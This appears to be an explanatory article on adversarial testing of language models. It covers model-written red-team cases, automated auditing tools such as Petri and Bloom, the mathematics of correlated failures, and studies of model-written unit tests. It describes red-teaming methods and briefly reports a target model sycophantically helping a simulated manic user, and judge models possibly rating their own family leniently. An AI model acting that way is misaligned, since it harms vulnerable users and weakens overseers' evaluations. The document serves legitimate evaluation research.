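# Adversarial test cases written by people or other models: finding the failures that a model's own tests miss

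## What is an adversarial test case, and who can write one?

An adversarial test case for a language model is an input likely to make the model fail, paired with a standard for judging whether it did. Developers use these cases to find faults before users do. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for product teams, defines adversarial inputs to include both open attempts to trick a model into unsafe output and innocent-looking requests that touch on something sensitive.

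Until 2022, people wrote most of these cases by hand. Language models now write many of them, which saves a lot of labour but raises a new concern that a model writing tests for itself or a closely related model may leave out the inputs that both get wrong.

### A small example

By February 2026, people were sharing a question online in which a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Chatbots frequently advised walking, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no other instructions, and the model never answered correctly.

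The *target* is the model or system under test, here Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *oracle* is the part of the case that specifies the correct result, here "drive". A *suite* is a set of cases that testers use together.

Even a one-word oracle takes work to apply. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned it into text patterns: 14 that count as advice to drive, 9 that count as advice to walk, and 12 that detect any mention of needing the car at the car wash. In one batch of twenty replies, six passed, seven mentioned the need for the car, and two did both, so the pass rate was 30% if only the answer counts and 10% if the reason must also be right. In the same experiments, an instruction to work through situation, task, action and result produced twenty correct answers out of twenty on its own, but none or six out of twenty inside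 a longer prompt of the kind that products use. The test's target is therefore the model plus its surrounding instructions, and the result holds for that combination.

Besides the target, every test has an *author*, which is whoever or whatever writes the case, and a *judge*, which decides whether the response is a failure. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division but calls the author the attack generator and the judge the evaluator. The judge has little to decide when the oracle is exact, such as "drive", but in effect supplies the standard when the oracle is loose, such as "does not encourage a user's delusions". One model can fill all three roles by writing the question, answering it and marking the answer.

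A *failure* is one wrong response to one case. A *failure mode* is a group of failures with the same cause or description. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) moved from a failure to a failure mode by keeping the structure of the car-wash question and changing the errand to filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away or replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across the three errands, six of the seven models together got 9 of 108 prompts right, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18. When the experimenters hid, neutralised or contradicted the distance in the car-wash question, every model moved towards "drive", so the short distance does seem to have pushed the models towards "walk". *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows the same mistake in Gemini and DeepSeek and calls it salience bias.

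A tester can define a failure mode narrowly, such as "errands that need the car", or broadly, such as "questions in which a conspicuous number distracts the model from an unstated requirement". Any count of failure modes depends on which description the tester picks.

### How models came to write tests

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) considered handwritten test cases too expensive to collect in large numbers or variety, so in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* they tried to replace some of them with cases written by a model. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weak points. The team tested a chatbot that ran on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. They also used Gopher to write the test cases, giving it the opening of a list, "List of questions to ask someone", and collecting half a million questions. A smaller Gopher model, which they had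 trained on conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots, flagged offensive replies. The target, author and judge therefore all came from one *model family*, meaning models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training method. Models in the same family are siblings.

The half-million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the model that wrote the questions when they drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive setting, the rate of offensive replies passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "What would you do if you were invisible?" These failures probably represent very few failure modes.

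Perez and colleagues also compared their results with the human-led conversations. Of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies most often associated with an offensive verdict, 37 did not occur in the human data. They concluded that model-written test cases complement human-written ones, which seems fair, although a missing phrase is weaker evidence than a missing failure mode would be. Perez led a second paper that year, on model-written evaluations.

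The automated auditing tools of 2025 and 2026 split the work of writing a test case between a person and a model. In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), a person writes a *seed instruction*, usually a paragraph describing a scenario. An *auditor* model turns the seed into a conversation with the target. It writes the user's messages, makes up the results of any tools the target calls, and can rewind to an earlier point to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript.

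Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows one seed through this process, from a person's idea to a conversation in which a model writes every word the target reads. The seed tells the auditor to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode and does not know it. The auditor might open by saying it has been up for two days and wants to empty its savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges caution, the auditor can rewind, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. In the worked example, the target then helps with the logistics, and the judge gives it 6 out of 10 for unprompted sycophancy.

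Anthropic described current models as poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but useful for producing variations once a person has framed the task. The pilot ran 111 seeds on 14 targets. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, so in some runs GPT-5 was the auditor, the target and the judge. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. The new ideas came from brainstorming, prompted mainly by real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. Anthropic also asked outsiders to contribute more.

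In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, alongside the release of Petri 3.0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and wanted it to be independent of any one laboratory. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and the user picks a model for each role. Petri has since reached at least version 3.0.9, according to Meridian Labs' changelog.

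*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the work to a model. A person describes a behaviour and can add example transcripts. A model then decides what to measure, writes the scenarios, runs them against the target and scores the results. Bloom is now an extension of Petri. One of its built-in descriptions, from Meridian Labs, is a two-sentence account of an assistant that secretly wants users to become attached to it. A model writes ten scenarios from that description.

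For the published comparison of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 carried out every step of Bloom, and several of the targets were other Claude models. To check the judging, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, which is good agreement. But that check covers only the judging, and it could not have revealed a scenario that Opus 4.1 never wrote.

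### Possible authors, from near to far

One can rank test authors by how little they share with the target model in training data, training method and habits.

1. The target itself, which writes its tests with the same knowledge and habits that produce its failures.
2. A sibling. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an add-on that tests models inside realistic product software, has a sample command with Claude Opus 4.6 as target and judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor.
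3. Another developer's model. The company and the later stages of training differ, though much of the public text that the models learned from is likely to be the same. The choice of model can matter a good deal: Gupta and colleagues found that it strongly affected the political slant of the questions Bloom produced. On the other hand, some failures cross company lines. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post on the blog of a firm that sells access to models, reports that nearly every major model got the car wash wrong.
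4. A search program, which alters an input step by step and keeps the changes that raise some score, such as the judge's estimate that the response is a failure. It has no notion of a sensible question unless its makers build one in, and Perez and colleagues chose a language model as author partly because search of this kind can end in nonsensical strings of characters.
5. A person, who has learned about cars by using them as well as by reading.

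This order is only a presumption about which authors are likely to share the target's oversights. The categories also overlap. A person may ask a chatbot for wording, and Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of search, to train a language model to write test cases. A search program works very differently from the target, but it may have to query the target at every step, which no other author has to do. Authors who differ from the target can still write weak tests. Purpura and colleagues note that crowdworkers can fall back on templates that add little coverage.

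### What "no model would think to write it" can mean

A *shared blind spot* is a kind of input that the target fails on and that the author tends not to write, or not to recognise as a failure. People often say more loosely that no model would think to write such a case, but that phrase covers three situations that need different remedies.

The model may write such cases too rarely for one to appear in a finite suite. If each new case independently has a probability *p* of being of the right kind, the chance that a suite of *n* cases contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a kind of case that comes up once in 10,000 attempts, a suite of 100 will miss it 99% of the time, while a suite of half a million will contain about fifty. Perez and colleagues expected this problem because a model gives some topics and groups of people more weight than others, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions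 partly for that reason. The remedy is a larger *budget*, which is the limit on the author's cases, queries to the target, hours or money.

A model may also never write a case unprompted but be able to write it once someone supplies the idea. Petri's seeds rest on this assumption. Perez and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022. They changed the opening of the list to ask for questions about a person's phone number, got 100,000 such questions, and found phone numbers in 3,206 of the chatbot's replies. The experiment shows that a one-line hint can be enough, but Gopher might also have asked about phone numbers without it. Likewise, a model that has never produced the car-wash question could probably write dozens of versions after reading a description of the trick. In such cases, more sampling without the hint may waste money.

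If a test suite contains no case of a failure mode, we can't tell from the suite whether its author writes such cases too rarely or never. It is therefore safer to ask whether the failure mode is *reachable* for that author, meaning that the author does produce a case of it within a stated budget and with stated hints. The car-wash failure could be unreachable for a model with 100 attempts and no hints, but easily reachable for the same model after one sentence of advice.

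A model can also write the right test case but miss the failure. If it writes the car-wash question with "walk" as the answer key, the suite contains the right input but marks every wrong reply as a pass. The same thing happens when the key is correct but the judge is wrong. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole failure modes. In Petri's pilot, GPT-5 as judge rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its ratings of other models were closer to theirs. Anthropic described the evidence that judges favor their own model family as slight, and it covers a handful of models from 2025.

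When the judge cannot detect a failure, catching it takes a different judge or a more reliable oracle. Adding more tests or giving the test author a hint does not help. To find phone numbers, Perez and colleagues searched the replies for strings of digits in the format of a phone number instead of using the Gopher classifier.

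## How can a shared blind spot be expressed in numbers?

A shared blind spot occurs when the target gets an input wrong and the test writer leaves out the same input. Engineers of safety-critical software faced a similar problem decades before language models. Their idea was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run on every input, and the majority decides the output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together on only one input in a million. Engineers therefore needed to know whether separate teams produce independent failures. With small changes, the mathematics they worked out also applies to tests.

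### Why programs written separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independence is unlikely even if the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program from a given process fails on input x. If a great many teams each wrote a version, θ(x) would be the share of versions that fail on x. For any one input, two such versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use, gives

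E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value we would get under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if practically every input is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.02 on half the inputs and 0.18 on the other half. The average version fails on 10% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1%. The actual rate is half of 0.0004 plus half of 0.0324, or 1.64%. Once the first version has failed, the input probably came from the harder half, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 10% to 16.4%.

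The excess can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts. A low failure rate is therefore no evidence that versions fail independently, as Eckhardt and Lee pointed out. In one of their own calculations, a majority vote among five versions reduced failures by a factor of about 100, while the independence formula predicted a factor of more than 100,000. They had no data to estimate θ and assumed a distribution they thought reasonable, so those factors are only illustrative.

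The best-known data came a year later from Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the faults the versions had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

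Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs as many as eight failed at once, and joint failures were far too common for the versions to have been failing independently. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when a questionnaire asked which parts of the problem were hardest for them, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

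Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some critics had misdescribed it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and again rejected independence. Redundancy still helped in the original experiment. According to the review by Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three of the students' versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some trios were considerably worse than some single versions.

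### When the programs come from different processes

Eckhardt and Lee draw both versions from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from its own, for example with a different programming language or a different way of testing. Each process then has its own difficulty function, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

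E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two processes tend to have high failure rates on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to have a high failure rate where the other's is low. Suppose the earlier numbers are reversed for process B, so that B fails on 18% of the inputs in A's easy half and on 2% in A's hard half. Each process still fails on 10% of inputs overall, but both fail on only 0.36% of inputs, compared with the 1% expected if their failures were independent. The covariance is the difference, −0.0064.

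Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They expected the difficulty functions of different processes to differ but be positively correlated. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from the faults in the students' programs that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce joint failures. If the same is true of language models, rewording the instructions to one model may not amount to a second process. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how far the theory carries over, by applying both formulas to model-written programs.

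### Two methods of finding faults

Testing differs slightly because there is only one program and the aim is to find its faults. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) adapts the model by replacing inputs with faults, so θ becomes the chance that a method misses a given fault. Two rounds of the same method leave a share E[θ²] of the faults undetected, while one round each of methods A and B leaves E[θ_A θ_B].

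They applied this to an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. Twenty-seven students checked the code by reading it and 36 tested it by running it. The two groups missed quite different things. In the second program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one particular fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. From miss rates of this kind, the model gives the following shares of faults that would remain after two rounds of work:

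| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| Checking once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| The same, if the methods were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Covariance | +0.004 | −0.038 |

Testing was the weaker method on both programs, but following checking with testing still worked better than checking again. This was true even for Program 1, where the covariance was slightly positive. A positive covariance is therefore no reason to reject a second method, because the alternative is usually to repeat the first one, and a repeat shares more of the first round's blind spots than a different method would.

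A negative covariance doesn't guarantee that mixing is best either. The checkers did badly on faults that involved one rule for labelling train routes, and the testers did well on them. If such faults made up half the total instead of a quarter, two rounds of testing would miss 19.2% of faults and a mixture of testing and checking would miss 19.4%, even though the covariance would be −0.024. The mixture would do worse because checking would be much less effective than testing.

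The paper also shows that if the methods are equally effective, both alone and in repeated use, it is best to divide a fixed amount of work among them as evenly as possible. Five rounds among three methods should be split two, two and one, rather than three, one and one. Littlewood and colleagues admit that methods are unlikely to be equally effective unless someone adjusts the effort to make them so.

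I would treat the percentages with some caution. They are based on students and sixteen planted faults, and they were calculated from individual miss rates, not measured in people working in pairs.

### A formula for missed failures

The fault-finding model compares two methods with each other. A shared blind spot in the present sense is a relation between an author and a target, so the formula needs one more change. What follows is an adaptation of Littlewood and Miller's equation, not a result that they or the later papers published. Let f(x) be the chance that the target fails on input x, and let w(x) be the chance that the suite tests x with an oracle and a judge good enough to recognise the failure. The share of inputs on which the target fails and the suite misses it is

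E[f(1 − w)] = E[f]·E[1 − w] + Cov(f, 1 − w)

The first term is what the suite would miss if its cases were chosen without regard to where the target fails, and the covariance corrects for any departure from that assumption. If the covariance is positive, the suite tends to leave out the inputs on which the target fails, so a positive value measures the shared blind spot. If it is negative, the author has some skill at choosing inputs on which the target fails.

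The formula assumes that, for any one input, the decision to test it doesn't depend on whether the target happened to fail on that occasion. A search program that uses the target's replies can violate this assumption when the replies vary from run to run. If the target always gives the same reply to a given input, f is either 0 or 1 and the assumption holds.

As an invented example, suppose the possible inputs fall into 100 regions of equal weight, and the target always fails on 20 of them and never on the rest. A model from the target's own family writes a suite that covers 60 regions, including only 6 of the failing ones. An outside author's suite covers 40 regions, including 10 of the failing ones.

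| | Suite from the target's family | Suite from the outside author |
|---|---|---|
| Regions covered | 60 | 40 |
| Failing regions covered | 6 | 10 |
| Failing regions missed | 14 | 10 |
| Expected misses if covariance were zero | 8 | 12 |
| Covariance | +0.06 | −0.02 |

The target fails on 0.20 of the regions and the family's suite leaves out 0.40 of them, so the first term is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. The suite misses failures in 0.14 of the regions, so the covariance is 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.06. The outside author's suite leaves out 0.60 of the regions, so its first term is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. It misses failures in 0.10 of the regions, so the covariance is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02.

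If 8 of the outside author's 10 failing regions are new, the two suites together cover 14 and miss 6. If the second suite had instead come from the target's family, also covering 60 regions, and had reached one new failing region, the two suites would miss 13. The outside author's suite covers fewer regions overall than this alternative but adds eight times as many new failing regions.

The number of new regions matters as well as the covariance. If the outside author's ten failing regions had included all six that the family's suite had already found, only four would be new and the two suites together would miss ten. To see how well two authors complement each other, one can apply the fault-finding model to the 20 failing regions alone. The family's suite misses 70% of them and the outside author misses 50%, so if the authors were independent, they would have 35% of the regions, or seven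 misses, in common. In the example they have six in common, which is slightly better.

Independence alone finds few failures. An author who picks five of the 100 regions at random has a covariance of zero on average, because the choice is unrelated to the target's failures. On average that author will hit one failing region, and there is a 70% chance that the family's suite missed it. A person with no knowledge of the subject may get similar results, because their cases differ from the model's but few of them land where the target fails.

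In practice, no tester knows that there are 20 failing regions. The family's suite finds failures in 6 of the 60 regions it covers, a rate of 10%. The target also fails in 14 of the 40 regions the suite leaves out, a rate of 35%, but the suite's results don't show this. Estimating the covariance requires failures found in some other way, such as by another author or through user complaints.

The weight given to each region also matters, because counting all regions equally treats a failure that users meet daily like one they meet once in a decade. The review by Littlewood and colleagues cites a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults were so small that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. A tester who finds many such faults scores well by number of faults but barely improves the product. For rare but disastrous failures, a tester may reasonably weight by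 harm instead of frequency.

The estimate can also depend on how finely the inputs are divided. Littlewood and colleagues replaced their individual faults with two classes, those that involved the train-route rule and those that didn't. For one round of checking and one of testing, the estimate of undetected faults hardly changed, from 18.9% to 18.8%. For two rounds of checking, it fell from 24.4% to 20.7%, because the classes hid differences in difficulty between the faults within them. Broad categories may therefore make repeated use of one author look more effective than it is. The close agreement for checking combined with testing surprised the researchers, and other classes might not do as well.

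### How many independent opinions is a group worth?

With more than two authors or judges, a table of every pair soon becomes unwieldy. A common shortcut is the *effective number*, which is the number of independent members that would carry the same information as the correlated group. The usual formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where ten people from one village tell a pollster less than ten people from all over the country:

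effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. If each member fails with probability p and any two members both fail with probability q, then ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)). The formula holds because the mean of k equally correlated scores has the same variance as the mean of this smaller number of independent scores.

In the first example above, where difficulty was 0.02 or 0.18, the excess is 0.0064 and ρ is about 0.07, so ten programs are equivalent to about six independent ones. In the example with five inputs, the programs are far more reliable, but ρ is about 0.64 and ten are equivalent to only about one and a half. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

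The formula assumes that all pairs have roughly the same correlation, but model families are an exception. Imagine six judges, three from each of two developers, with correlations of 0.9 within a developer and 0.1 between developers. The average over all pairs is 0.42, which makes the six worth 1.9 independent judges. One judge from each developer would be worth 1.8, so the other four add almost nothing. Adding one judge from a third developer to that pair, again with correlations of 0.1, would raise the figure to 2.5. The average correlation doesn't show which judge to add. Eckhardt and Lee similarly questioned whether an earlier model of software failures could capture the chance of joint failure with one coefficient, because that chance varies with the input.

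The effective number suits judges whose scores are averaged. It is a rougher guide for test authors, because their cases are pooled and only one author needs to find a failure. The number of failing regions each author adds is more informative, when a tester can measure it.

A majority vote among judges can be wrong more often than a single judge. On an input that 60% of possible judges get wrong, one judge errs with probability 0.6, and a majority of three independent judges errs with probability 0.648. Adding more judges of the same kind raises the probability further. Using different methods does not always help either. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct three methods, equally reliable on average, for which a majority vote of one program from each is worse than a vote of three programs from a single method.

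## Why do a model's own tests miss its failures?

The covariance in the formula for missed failures measures how strongly an author tends to leave out the inputs on which the target fails, but it doesn't explain why. Most of the evidence on causes comes from software, because a researcher can run a program and compare its output with that of a correct one. In this setting, the system under test is a program, often one written by a language model. The test case is usually a *unit test*, a few lines of code that call the program with a chosen input and assert what the output should be, with the assertion serving as the oracle.

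A unit test can miss a fault in two ways. Its input may not *trigger* the fault, meaning that the faulty program gives the same output as a correct one. Or the input may trigger the fault, but the assertion accepts the wrong output. A test *detects* a fault only if it triggers the fault and its assertion fails.

### How much do model-written tests miss?

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TCGBench, a collection of 1,840 problems from three programming-competition sites, with an average of about 37 wrong programs submitted by contestants per problem. Three models (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) each used the problem descriptions to write 50 test cases per problem, including inputs and expected outputs. Many of the cases were wrong, and only a small share passed a check against a correct program.

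The resulting suites mostly caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs. They caught every known wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems, although the paper elsewhere gives 11.3% for one of the sites, AtCoder. Missing one of 37 wrong programs is enough to fail this second standard, so a suite that caught each one independently with a probability of 60% would almost never pass. A rate near 10% therefore suggests that some problems are easy to test and others very hard, much as some inputs are harder than others in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

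The models' own programs also passed model-written tests much more often than AtCoder's official ones. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests fail to challenge the model's biases. That may be right, but more programs pass a weak test suite than a strong one, whoever wrote it. The two Qwen models date from 2024 and the DeepSeek model from March 2025, so I don't expect the percentages to hold for current models.

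### The misconception enters the oracle

A model that misreads a task when it writes the program may misread it the same way when it writes the expected output. The test then accepts the wrong answer as correct.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five models write 233,300 Python programs. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. To get more faults, the team had them write half of the programs from task descriptions with deliberate defects, such as ambiguities or omissions. Of the 73,785 faulty programs, the team kept 6,066, at most one per task and model, choosing the one whose fault the fewest tests triggered. Model-written test suites triggered between 32% and 39% of these faults on average, depending on how the team selected the tests, but detected only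 1–2% of them.

Seeing the faulty program can mislead a test author, so the team tried again without it. They gave each model the task description and an input known to trigger the fault, and asked only for the assertion. The highest detection rate among the twenty combinations of model and benchmark was 28.6%, for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench. Eighteen of the twenty had rates below 14%.

These percentages count all the faults, including those for which no test had found a triggering input. GPT-5-mini's tests had triggered 77% of the BigCodeBench faults, so its success rate on those faults was perhaps 37%. Detection improved only in suites selected by mutation testing, which plants small artificial faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch. It did not change in suites selected by coverage, meaning how much of the program the tests run. Hamidi and colleagues explain that new assertions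 leave coverage unchanged, but better assertions should still detect more faults, so the best figure of "near 30%" may be too low.

A model can also write a wrong assertion without misunderstanding the task. Some descriptions can be read in more than one way, and the benchmark's reference program implements only one reading. The model may also understand the task but make a mistake when working out the output. Selecting the hardest fault for each task probably makes both problems more common in the sample.

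Models write much better tests when given much stronger hints. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), the prompt described each bug and included the patch that fixed it. The model's tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The paper acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because people wrote those tests without knowing about the bugs. Still, the result suggests that models can often write the right test when the prompt contains the correct behaviour. In Hamidi and colleagues' experiment, the model had to work it out from a description.

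### The author copies the program it is testing

Most tools for writing unit tests put the program in the prompt. If the program is wrong, the model may treat the wrong behaviour as intended and write a test that the program passes.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured this on 318 Java methods (named pieces of a program) containing 233 real bugs from open-source projects. One method compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to the same three letters in a different kind of text object, but the buggy version returns "false". With that version in the prompt, a model wrote a test asserting that "false" was correct.

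Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and effective if it does the reverse. They ran 11 models from six developers, none newer than 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1. The averages were:

| What the prompt contained | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed method | 0.46% | 8.51% |
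| The buggy method | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The buggy method and a description that the model wrote from it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| That description alone | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither the method nor a description | 1.62% | 2.52% |

Every prompt also included surrounding code, such as the method's name and parameters. The first row shows how much the buggy code reduces the number of bugs found, though it is not a realistic option because a tester with the fixed version would not need the test. Surprisingly, the last row shows that the models did better without the method or a description than with the buggy code, finding the bug in an average of 55 of the 318 methods rather than 45. Adding a description to the buggy code helped little, while replacing the code with the description raised the number to 73.

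The percentages of misguided tests are small partly because the definition is strict. An earlier study by Huang and colleagues counted every test that passed on buggy code as misguided. Zhao and colleagues found that about 94% of such tests also pass on the fixed version, so those tests are harmless even though they miss the bug.

The more capable reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, copied bugs into their tests more often than the other models did. When given buggy code, 4.6% of their tests were misguided, compared with 2.9% for the others. They also wrote slightly more effective tests from fixed code. A model that follows code more closely may also reproduce more of its faults.

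People wrote these bugs, so the effect doesn't depend on the tests and the faulty program coming from the same source. Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability that three open models assigned to tests written by other developers' models. All three assigned misguided tests a higher probability when the prompt contained the buggy code than when it contained the fixed code. Switching to another developer's model is therefore unlikely to stop the copying if the prompt still contains the program.

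In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) used the same five models as Hamidi and colleagues, but had each model write tests for its own faulty programs. For each task they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, and discarded programs that failed more than half of them. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. Adding the program to the prompt lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model.

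Removing the description from prompts that also contained the program lowered detection by only another 1.9 points on average. Common prompting techniques did not help either. The team asked the models to summarise the program first, to reason step by step, or to check their draft tests with a series of questions, but detection stayed 13 to 16 points lower than when the models saw only the description. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the self-checking method and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Both sets ran more than 97% of the programs' lines.

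Tests written from the description alone also tended to trigger fewer faults but detect more. This suggests that their assertions made the difference, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the assertions directly. On one benchmark, even tests written from vague or incomplete descriptions detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the faulty program.

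### The author repeats its favourite inputs

A test with a correct oracle still misses a fault if its input never triggers it. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines which inputs models choose. GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions using four prompting methods, producing 14,320 test files in total. The analysis covers the roughly 72% that ran properly.

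For each function, the researchers listed the unusual inputs that its parameters allow and checked whether the tests included them. Tests covered both values of true-or-false parameters about 93% of the time, but covered empty inputs in 39% of cases, null inputs (where a value is missing) in 35%, and negative numbers in 24%. The researchers also deleted the code that handles errors to see whether any test would fail. On their scale from 0 to 1, the tests scored 0.10 for error handling and 0.31 for the fallback branch that runs when no listed option applies.

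The true coverage may be somewhat higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29% of the inputs. Still, the three least covered categories were the same for every model and prompting method. Negative and empty inputs were also poorly covered in a separate set of 700 simple functions.

The models were able to produce many of the inputs they had missed. When the prompt asked for a written plan of inputs and error conditions before the tests, without mentioning a specific fault, coverage of null inputs doubled for GPT-5.4 (from 33% to 66%) and Gemini-3.6-flash (from 31% to 62%). Gemma-4-31B improved only from 22% to 33%.

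Ma and colleagues tried to put a number on the cost of repetition. Suppose one test catches a wrong program with average probability *p*. They start from the formula for *n* independent tests, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and replace *n* with Kish's effective number, whose limit is 1/ρ. Here ρ is the correlation between the tests' catches. As the suite grows, the detection rate levels off at about

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

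With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, any number of tests is equivalent to at most 20 independent ones, so the limit is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Fifty tests would reach 0.78 and a thousand would reach 0.87. If the tests were independent, fifty would already exceed 0.99.

This is an approximation, as Ma and colleagues say. Kish's number gives the right variance for the number of catches, but the chance of no catch at all depends on more than the variance. Two invented groups of wrong programs show how much this can matter. Both have *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05:

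- In one group, the author's tests can never catch 31% of the programs, and each test has a 14.5% chance of catching any of the others. Detection can't rise above 69%.
- In the other, each test has a 16.7% chance of catching any program in one half and a 3.3% chance of catching any in the other half. With enough tests, detection approaches 100%.

Detection can rise no higher than the share of wrong programs that the author's tests have some chance of catching, and *p* and ρ do not determine that share. In practice, detection on TCGBench levelled off below 100%. But in that experiment the model supplied randomly generated inputs and a correct program supplied the answers, so the plateau is better evidence about random inputs than about the inputs a model tends to choose. The plateau also doesn't rule out slow gains in detection with many more tests.

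### The author does not notice its own errors

A model may be able to recognise an error in someone else's work and still leave the same error alone in its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting identical errors in two places. In one condition the user's message contains the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

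1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages and 40% of the same errors in its own replies would have a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025.

The gap seems to come largely from training. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction, while data produced by reasoning models contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Current reasoning models may therefore have much less of this problem, so the 64.5% figure should not be applied to them.

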